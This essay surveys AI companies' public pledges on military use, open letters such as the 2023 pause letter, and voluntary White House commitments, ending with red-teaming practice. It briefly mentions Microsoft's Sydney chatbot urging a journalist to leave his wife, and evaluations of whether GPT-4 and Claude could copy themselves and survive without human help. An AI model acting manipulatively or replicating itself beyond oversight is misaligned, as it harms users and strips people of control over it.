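### What the principles ruled out

Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or any other technology whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". In the same post, it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

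Staff had asked Google to ban all warfare technology, but its pledge was narrower. It is unclear whether the new rule would have excluded Maven, because software that identifies objects in drone footage can help soldiers choose targets, but Google described the contract's purpose as saving lives. Peter Asaro, who had organised a letter from academics against Maven, found the surveillance rule too vague because governments disagree about what the norms are. Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* quotes him as saying that how the company enacted the principles would matter more than the statement.

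The principles mostly recorded a settlement between Google's staff and its cloud business. Staff, who had already forced Google out of Maven, got a written rule on weapons, and the cloud business could still sell to armed forces.

Even if Google's AI principles began as a record of existing trends, they may have influenced one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Amazon was the favourite, so Google may have expected to lose and cited the principles as a more dignified reason for leaving.

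### The pledge against autonomous weapons

In July 2018 DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, signed a separate pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute. Signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone else in doing so (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). DeepMind signed as an organisation. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* records that DeepMind's three founders and Elon Musk signed as individuals.

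The pledge covered only weapons that could identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. It did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons. DeepMind could have worked on something like Maven without breaking the pledge, as long as people still decided whom to kill. The pledge set up no inspections or penalties, and it did not bind the rest of Google.

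Signing the pledge also required little change. Time reported in 2024 that when Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's leaders made it promise never to use their technology for military purposes. If so, the pledge restated a position DeepMind had held for at least four years. Many of the other signatories, such as the XPRIZE Foundation, were never likely to build weapons, so most of the apparent compliance came from organisations that would have complied anyway. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, nevertheless praised AI leaders for "shifting from talk to action".

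The pledge became more demanding in 2023, with no change to its wording, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit went on to build the Gemini models that Google sells to businesses and governments.

### Defence contracts and staff objections, 2021 to 2024

Google's military business grew while the weapons clause was in force. In 2021 it won a share of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion.

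Neither contract clearly broke the 2018 rule. A cloud service has no single purpose, and Google had said that one factor it would weigh was whether it was supplying "general-purpose tools". The principles had left room for such work from the start, so this is not quite decoupling.

In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Nimbus. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter arguing that involvement with militaries violated the AI principles. They asked managers to investigate whether armed forces were using DeepMind's technology and to cut off any that were. Time reported on the letter that August and found that the signatories had received no meaningful response. Google maintained that Nimbus was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons. Staff could cite the principles but had no way to make the company accept their interpretation.

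### The removal of the weapons clause

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its whole list of applications it would not pursue, including the rule on surveillance, and replaced it with a promise so broad that almost any contract could satisfy it. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the new promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law.

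Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks for it. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

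The post does not mention weapons. Its first two reasons could justify almost any revision, and only the competition between countries is relevant to why Google would drop this promise. Hassabis, who had signed the autonomous weapons pledge in 2018, was announcing the end of a broader promise without naming it.

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. That timing is only weak evidence of political pressure. Rivals had been moving the same way for a year, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all made their models available to American defence customers.

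Google's deletion of the clause is some evidence that it had mattered. If it had constrained nothing, Google could have left it alone and avoided a day of bad headlines. The clause may have blocked contracts that Google wanted, or managers may have been tired of hearing employees quote it. In either case it caused problems for the company, although Google could remove it by editing a web page.

### OpenAI's ban and the agreements of 2026

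OpenAI had given up a broader rule a year earlier. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy for customers banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. OpenAI removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted clearer rules and was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The new policy therefore recorded a change in conduct that had already begun. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to defend against drones.

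By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. OpenAI and Musk's xAI agreed, and Google followed in April with a deal covering classified networks. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Google contract says the company's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, also read the contract as requiring Google to remove any safeguard in its models that blocked a lawful use.

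If the Pentagon put Gemini into a weapon that chose its own human targets, Google DeepMind would be supporting that weapon's use, which it pledged in 2018 not to do. The company might never find out. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, so there is no evidence of a breach. But Google has given up much of its ability to prevent one. Musk personally made the same promise in 2018, and his company has accepted similar contract terms.

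Asked about companies that once broadly prohibited military work, Tegmark told Axios, "Boy oh boy has that changed" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic included limits in the terms under which the military used its Claude models, and the Pentagon penalized the company for keeping them. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

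American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry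 for national defence, to make it supply Claude without limits.

Amodei publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the government's current name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable.

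That position is weaker than the Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, whose signatories agreed that people should never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. Yet Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, resisted the Pentagon's terms despite serious consequences, while Google and xAI accepted them.

On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and signed a formal designation on March 3.

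Anthropic described the damage differently to different audiences. It told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", while Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. The estimate given to the court assumed that the full ban would stand, but Lin suspended the ban on March 26. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, a record, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. The company could evidently survive the financial damage, but Amodei could not have been sure of that in February.

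Courts have disagreed about what Anthropic was being penalised for. Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She noted that on March 4, a day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". That email would be hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November.

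Hegseth had tied his ultimatum to the contract terms, so Anthropic would probably have faced some penalty for keeping the limits, whatever it said in public. The public quarrel may explain why the penalty went so far beyond losing a contract.

Anthropic kept two written limits even when doing so hurt the company, though it had already dropped most of its other restrictions on military use. It is less clear that it kept them because they were written down. The people who set the limits still ran the company, and Amodei had argued for similar ones in an essay that January. They might well have refused the same uses without a written policy. The contract terms did help them in one respect. The Pentagon had accepted both limits for about two years and had to demand a change, so Amodei could present his refusal as keeping to an existing arrangement.

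Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation: the limits are central to Anthropic's brand. A company that sells itself as careful would lose something by giving way. But Amodei had defended the limits in private emails since December, explaining in detail how the models fail, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Private arguments are better evidence of motive than a public statement, though concern for the brand could have prompted some of them too.

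### Staff, governments and rivals

Google employees signed letters against Pentagon contracts in 2018 and 2026, and both times managers at first refused to change course. Google gave way in 2018. In 2026 about 600 people signed when news of the likely deal leaked, and the number later reached around 1,000, but Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The different outcomes suggest that a well-argued letter is not enough on its own to change the company's decision.

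Employees had lost bargaining power in the meantime. Nolan's sources describe layoffs, and managers who hoped that AI might replace engineers. After Maven, Google also closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. Many employees did not know about the 2026 contract because the company had never clearly announced it. (Staff pressure over the speed of AI development later in 2026 is a separate matter.)

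Pressure still had some effect at OpenAI. The company had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits before making its own deal with the Pentagon. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, though OpenAI had published less of its text. OpenAI employees also backed Anthropic in court, as an appeal brief by Anthropic (2026) records.

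Government demand best explains the wording of the 2026 contracts, since Hegseth had made "any lawful use" a condition of doing business. It does not fully explain Google's change of policy, because the company had dropped its weapons clause eleven months before Hegseth's order. Competition is not a full explanation either, because Amazon and Microsoft were already selling to the Pentagon in 2018, when Google left Maven. Most likely, Google's managers had long wanted defence work, but staff opposition made it too difficult for a time. As that opposition weakened, rivals' contracts and greater pressure from the Pentagon gave managers further reasons to go ahead. The written principles may have delayed some of this work, but they did not prevent it.

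Competition did more to limit the effect of Anthropic's refusal. Hegseth told the company in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

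## Open letters of 2023 and 2025 calling for a pause or a ban

Most people who signed the best-known open letters about AI in 2023 and 2025 could not put pressure on the companies by threatening to resign, as the Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 could. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar AI Principles, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence.

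### What the pause letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on March 14, 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every important developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

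The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio (a pioneer of deep learning) and the heads of several other non-profit groups. The other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the institute suggested judging a system by how much computation was used to train it.

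More than 1,100 people had signed by the time the letter became public, and the total later reached 31,810. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign. Amodei explained in 2026 why he had rejected a slowdown in 2023. On March 30 Fortune (2023) reported that nobody at OpenAI had signed. Mollman (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai would not commit Google to a pause either.

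The Future of Life Institute cited the biologists' pause of the 1970s as proof that scientists can stop their work. But some of those biologists were halting their own experiments, while most of the people whose work the 2023 letter would have paused did not sign it.

The 2023 letter cited OpenAI's own words in support of a pause. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories replied, "That point is now."

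### What the developers did in the next six months

The table covers the six months to late September 2023.

| Developer | What it released or announced | Was it training a system more powerful than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New features and a business version of ChatGPT | No, according to Altman |
| Google | PaLM 2, in May | Yes, almost certainly (Gemini) |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, in July | Not known |
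| Meta | Llama 2, in July | Not known |
| xAI | Musk announced the company in July | Probably not; its first model, Grok, came out in November and was weaker than GPT-4 |

Google is the clearest case of refusal. On May 10, seven weeks after the letter's date, Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest version of Gemini took about 5.0 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, against 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Both estimates are imprecise, but they differ by more than a factor of two, so Gemini was almost certainly the kind of system the signatories wanted stopped.

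OpenAI seems to have done what the letter asked. On April 13 Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail and that an early version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2023). On May 16 he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. In June he said GPT-5 was "nowhere close", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

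OpenAI's earlier schedule suggests that the letter did not cause the gap between GPT-4 and its successor, although the dates alone might give that impression. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. If he was right that no successor was in training in April, the gap had already lasted more than six months when the letter appeared. OpenAI was also short of chips, and Altman joked at the hearing that the less people used its products, the better.

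Altman also rejected the letter's reasoning. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he argues that developers need audits and safety standards, "not a calendar clock pause". He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and have to stop, but said it had seen no reason to do so yet. Like OpenAI's earlier "at some point", his answer gave no date.

By November 13 OpenAI was working on GPT-5, and Altman expected it to need more data than earlier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023). "Working on" a model can mean preparing data and running small tests. OpenAI did not announce until May 2024 that it was training a successor to GPT-4, as Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. If the main training run began around then, the gap lasted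 far longer than the six months the signatories had requested, which is another sign that it was unrelated to their request. Nobody outside OpenAI could check when training began, so even if this gap counts as a pause, it was not the verifiable one they wanted.

The claim that the letter slowed the labs requires that their leaders knew about it and were persuaded by it. Altman and Pichai both knew about it, but neither was persuaded, so the claim fails.

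### Musk's signature and xAI

Musk registered xAI as a company in Nevada on March 9, 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, so he was already preparing to develop AI when he asked other developers to pause.

Musk did not break the letter's terms, because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI had none in 2023. After the six months the letter called for, though, he showed no interest in a slower pace. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 22 times as many as GPT-4. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations.

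A six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have suited a new company that needed time to catch up. Musk had feared AI since before he helped found OpenAI, so he may also have signed out of sincere concern. Either way, his signature was a poor predictor of what his company would do.

### What the signatories expected

For *Why They're Worried*, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signatories why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They wrote to 143 people, received 37 responses and spoke to 21 of the signatories. Almost none had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause, and several did not think a pause was the right request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

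The signatories wanted their concerns to be heard. Some were addressing regulators, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, who thought that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Others wanted the public to pay attention, and many cared more about misinformation or lost jobs than about extinction.

A few hoped to help the developers themselves. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust one another to do the same. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, suggested the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know, and Google's conduct that spring does not support his view.

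About a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted for their survey replied, and they may differ from the rest. The timing is a bigger problem, because the survey ran that spring, when it was already fairly clear that no lab would stop, and people tend to remember expecting what happened.

The organisers' accounts show some sign of this. In its published answers of March 31, the institute described its "central hope" as a pause during which companies would coordinate on safety. By September its president, Max Tegmark, said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). The March answers also mention building political will, so Tegmark did not invent the second aim afterwards, but he made it the main one only after the first had failed.

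### Why chief executives could sign the extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed this time, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but none from Meta did.

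The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* doesn't specify who should reduce the risk, how or by when, and it doesn't mention training or releasing models. Amodei could therefore sign it on May 30 and release Claude 2 six weeks later without contradicting himself. He could even argue that building safer models was his way of reducing the risk. The statement was deliberately brief, and its stated purpose was to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

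The statement recorded opinions the chief executives already held. Altman and Hassabis had both been warning about AI since before OpenAI existed, and early in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us".

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and in 2023 these companies were raising billions of dollars. But several of the signatories had voiced the same fear years before they had anything to sell. The signatures themselves are little evidence either way, because signing required no sacrifice and both sincere and cynical executives would have done it.

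### Hearings and the effect of ChatGPT

The pause letter had at least one effect on campaigners. Holly Elmore, the founder of the protest group PauseAI US, has written that she took the word "pause" from the letter and was inspired by polls that followed it. Her group calls for an indefinite pause and receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. That gives her some reason to speak well of the letter, but the group's name is hard to explain without it.

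Claims about influence on governments are broader but less well supported. Tegmark credited the letter with bringing about "this sorely needed conversation", including Senate hearings. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. It listed voters' worries, the safety commitments the White House obtained from companies and a rush to regulate among the events that followed.

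All of this also followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of GPT-4. These products alarmed the people who signed the letter, and they would have attracted politicians' attention without it. Fortune (2023) described the letter as a response to GPT-4. One signatory, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told senators that he had turned from technical writing to policy in mid-February, before the letter existed. He was frightened by Microsoft's decision to keep its chatbot Sydney on the market after the chatbot had urged a journalist to leave his wife.

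The senators at the May 16 hearing explained their interest in a similar way. Josh Hawley said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Richard Blumenthal opened by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written, read in a computer-generated copy of his voice. The senators' remarks are better evidence than Tegmark's recollection four months later, because they made them before anyone was assigning credit for the hearing.

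Interest in ChatGPT can account for the senators' wish to talk about AI, but not for their discussion of a six-month halt. Hawley put that proposal to the witnesses and mentioned the people who had called for it, so the letter influenced his questions. The answers did not favour a halt. Altman opposed a pause, and Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that one was practical. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and now cared more about limiting the large-scale release of models. Among the senators, Cory Booker said "nobody's pausing" and described AI development as "a race", and Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait.

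The institute also pointed to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, which used the letter to press governments to apply its ethical framework for AI. UNESCO's members had adopted that framework in 2021, so UNESCO was repeating an earlier request. A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) listed the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, among the encouraging developments since the letter. Aguirre, who heads the institute, did not claim that the letter had produced the act, and he conceded that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

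### The UK summit and safety institute

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration there, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Aguirre had told Axios in September that the British process was now the best hope for slowing AI down. If either of the 2023 texts changed what a government did, the summit and the institute are the most likely examples.

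The order of events weakens the case that the pause letter led to Britain's safety institute. The institute grew out of a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government announced that taskforce on March 13, 2023, nine days before the date on the letter and a day before the release of GPT-4. At first, the taskforce was meant to help Britain build and use such models as well as make them safe.

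The summit's focus on extreme risks came later, and the extinction statement might have contributed to it. Sunak announced the summit on June 7, eight days after the statement appeared. On October 26 he quoted the statement in full in a speech about the summit.

However, Sunak may have decided to hold the summit for other reasons. On May 24, six days before the statement, he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the government's account of the meeting mentions "existential threats". He had thus heard the warning in person from three men who were about to sign the statement. Officials had probably also begun planning a summit before the week in which he announced it. His quotation of the statement in October shows that he found it useful for defending a decision he had already made, but it is only weak evidence that the statement influenced that decision, which Collier would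 call a "straw in the wind".

ChatGPT cannot fully explain the summit's focus, because alarm about chatbots could just as well have led to a summit on jobs, copyright or fake news. Somebody persuaded the British government to concentrate on the most capable models. The laboratory leaders and the government's own advisers had better access to Sunak than any open letter provided.

### Whether respectability prepared later action

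Defenders of both texts can accept most of this and still argue that the texts mattered. In their view, people who worried about AI had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, and the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives removed that fear, which made later measures easier to propose. This is plausible and fits what the signatories of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the pause letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Inflection was building large models, so he had an interest in saying this. The heads of three leading labs endorsed the extinction statement two months later, which suggests that the letter did little damage.

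The argument about respectability, if stated loosely, is open to Skinner's objection to claims about atmosphere. It becomes testable if it predicts something that ChatGPT alone would not have produced. British government papers from before and after May 30, 2023, could show whether officials added extinction to their plans for the summit because of the statement. Inside a lab, a message from that summer in which a safety researcher cited the chief executive's signature to win a delay or a larger budget would be nearly conclusive evidence. Repeated surveys of AI researchers could show whether more of them were willing to voice such fears publicly just after the statement than the existing trend would predict.

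No such message has come to light, but the labs keep most of their internal documents private. Companies can still be roughly compared. If signing had mattered, those whose leaders signed should have begun to behave differently from Meta, whose leaders did not. In July 2023 Meta made the same safety commitments to the White House as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Unlike them, it let people download its Llama models, but it had started doing so in February, before either text was published.

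The best evidence of influence comes from politicians. Like Sunak, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the extinction statement, in his case in the months before he proposed his ban on superintelligence. He could point out that the people building the technology had signed it, which made the warning hard to dismiss. But he could have quoted the executives' earlier speeches and interviews to nearly the same effect.

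### The 2025 call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the pause letter, it has no time limit.

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories to a call for a ban on superintelligence, and the total has since passed 134,000. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, along with five Nobel laureates. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) also names Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, as signatories. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on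 AI safety. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk were not among the first to sign. Three of them had previously called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but a ban would have applied to their own plans.

The breadth of the list shows that the concern had spread well beyond computer science, but the statement may only have recorded this. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, according to a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2023, Tegmark had cited a poll in which about two thirds wanted some kind of pause. The questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign of a recent shift in opinion that the statement could have caused.

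The 2025 statement is also harder than the pause letter to test against what companies did. Governments would impose the ban it calls for, and it asks nothing of companies in the meantime. It sets no threshold like "more powerful than GPT-4", so a developer can maintain that its current model is not superintelligence and that the next one won't be either. Some companies instead used the term openly. Meta had named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team on November 6, fifteen days after the statement came out.

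## Companies' promises to governments, 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, but four months later their companies made a set of promises to the White House. Companies made a second set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Unlike the open letters, these promises committed the companies themselves, and some were specific enough for outsiders to check.

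### The eight White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would:

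1. have staff and outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who copies them run it) from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them;
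6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each major new model;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where these commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, which excluded GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. All the signatories intended to keep the promises until regulations covered much the same issues. The White House set no penalties for breaking the promises and appointed nobody to check compliance.

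### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

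The average company scored 53%, although the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically |
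| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 joined a government consortium, but only two gave a government access to their models |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only two companies covered every risk on the White House list |
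| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last figure needs a correction or at least a warning, because the same paper also gives it as 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables. This doesn't affect the leading laboratories' scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting model weights, and Meta earned none.

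### What the scores leave out

The study has no baseline. Wang and colleagues used a language model to help search for evidence, and they asked it what each company had done since the beginning of 2023. A practice that a company started in February 2023 could therefore earn the same point as one it started the day after signing. Every company in the study had also signed, so unlike von Stein's work on the IMF treaty, the study has no non-signatories for comparison.

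Wang and colleagues count undisclosed compliance as no compliance, but the companies promised to publish what they did only in the sixth commitment. A company that protects its model weights well also has good reason not to describe how. The 17% is therefore better evidence of how little companies disclose than of how badly they protect their models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each indicator on weights, at least one company had published something.

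Scores can also be too high. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If this is accurate, OpenAI's practice was decoupled from its promise, and a score based on published documents would miss that.

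The pattern of high scores fits screening. The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Forum membership itself raised a company's score on two indicators, but those two can account for at most 7 percentage points of the gap.

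Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on average than those that signed in September, at 69% against 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Inflection was the only July signatory outside the forum, and its score of 37%, below the September average, supports their explanation. But Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

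Wang and colleagues do not claim that the promises caused any of this conduct. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show whether they changed their actions "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments". The closest example they found was an Anthropic web page listing the company's promises beside its actions. Such a page would be much more useful for judging influence if it also gave the date each practice began.

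### Red-teaming before and after the signing

Red-teaming is a useful example because some earlier records of it exist. Wang and colleagues scored companies' red-teaming on three indicators. Seven companies earned the point for internal red-teaming and eight for red-teaming by outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering all the listed risks, which range from biological weapons to a model's ability to copy itself.

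The companies were already doing much of what they promised the White House in July 2023. The law firm Slaughter and May said that month that they already red-teamed their models before release. Anthropic had published a study of its own red-teaming in 2022, and OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 describes testing by more than 50 outside experts. Even for the most unusual item on the White House list, there was a precedent in the work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. It had already tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and survive without human help.

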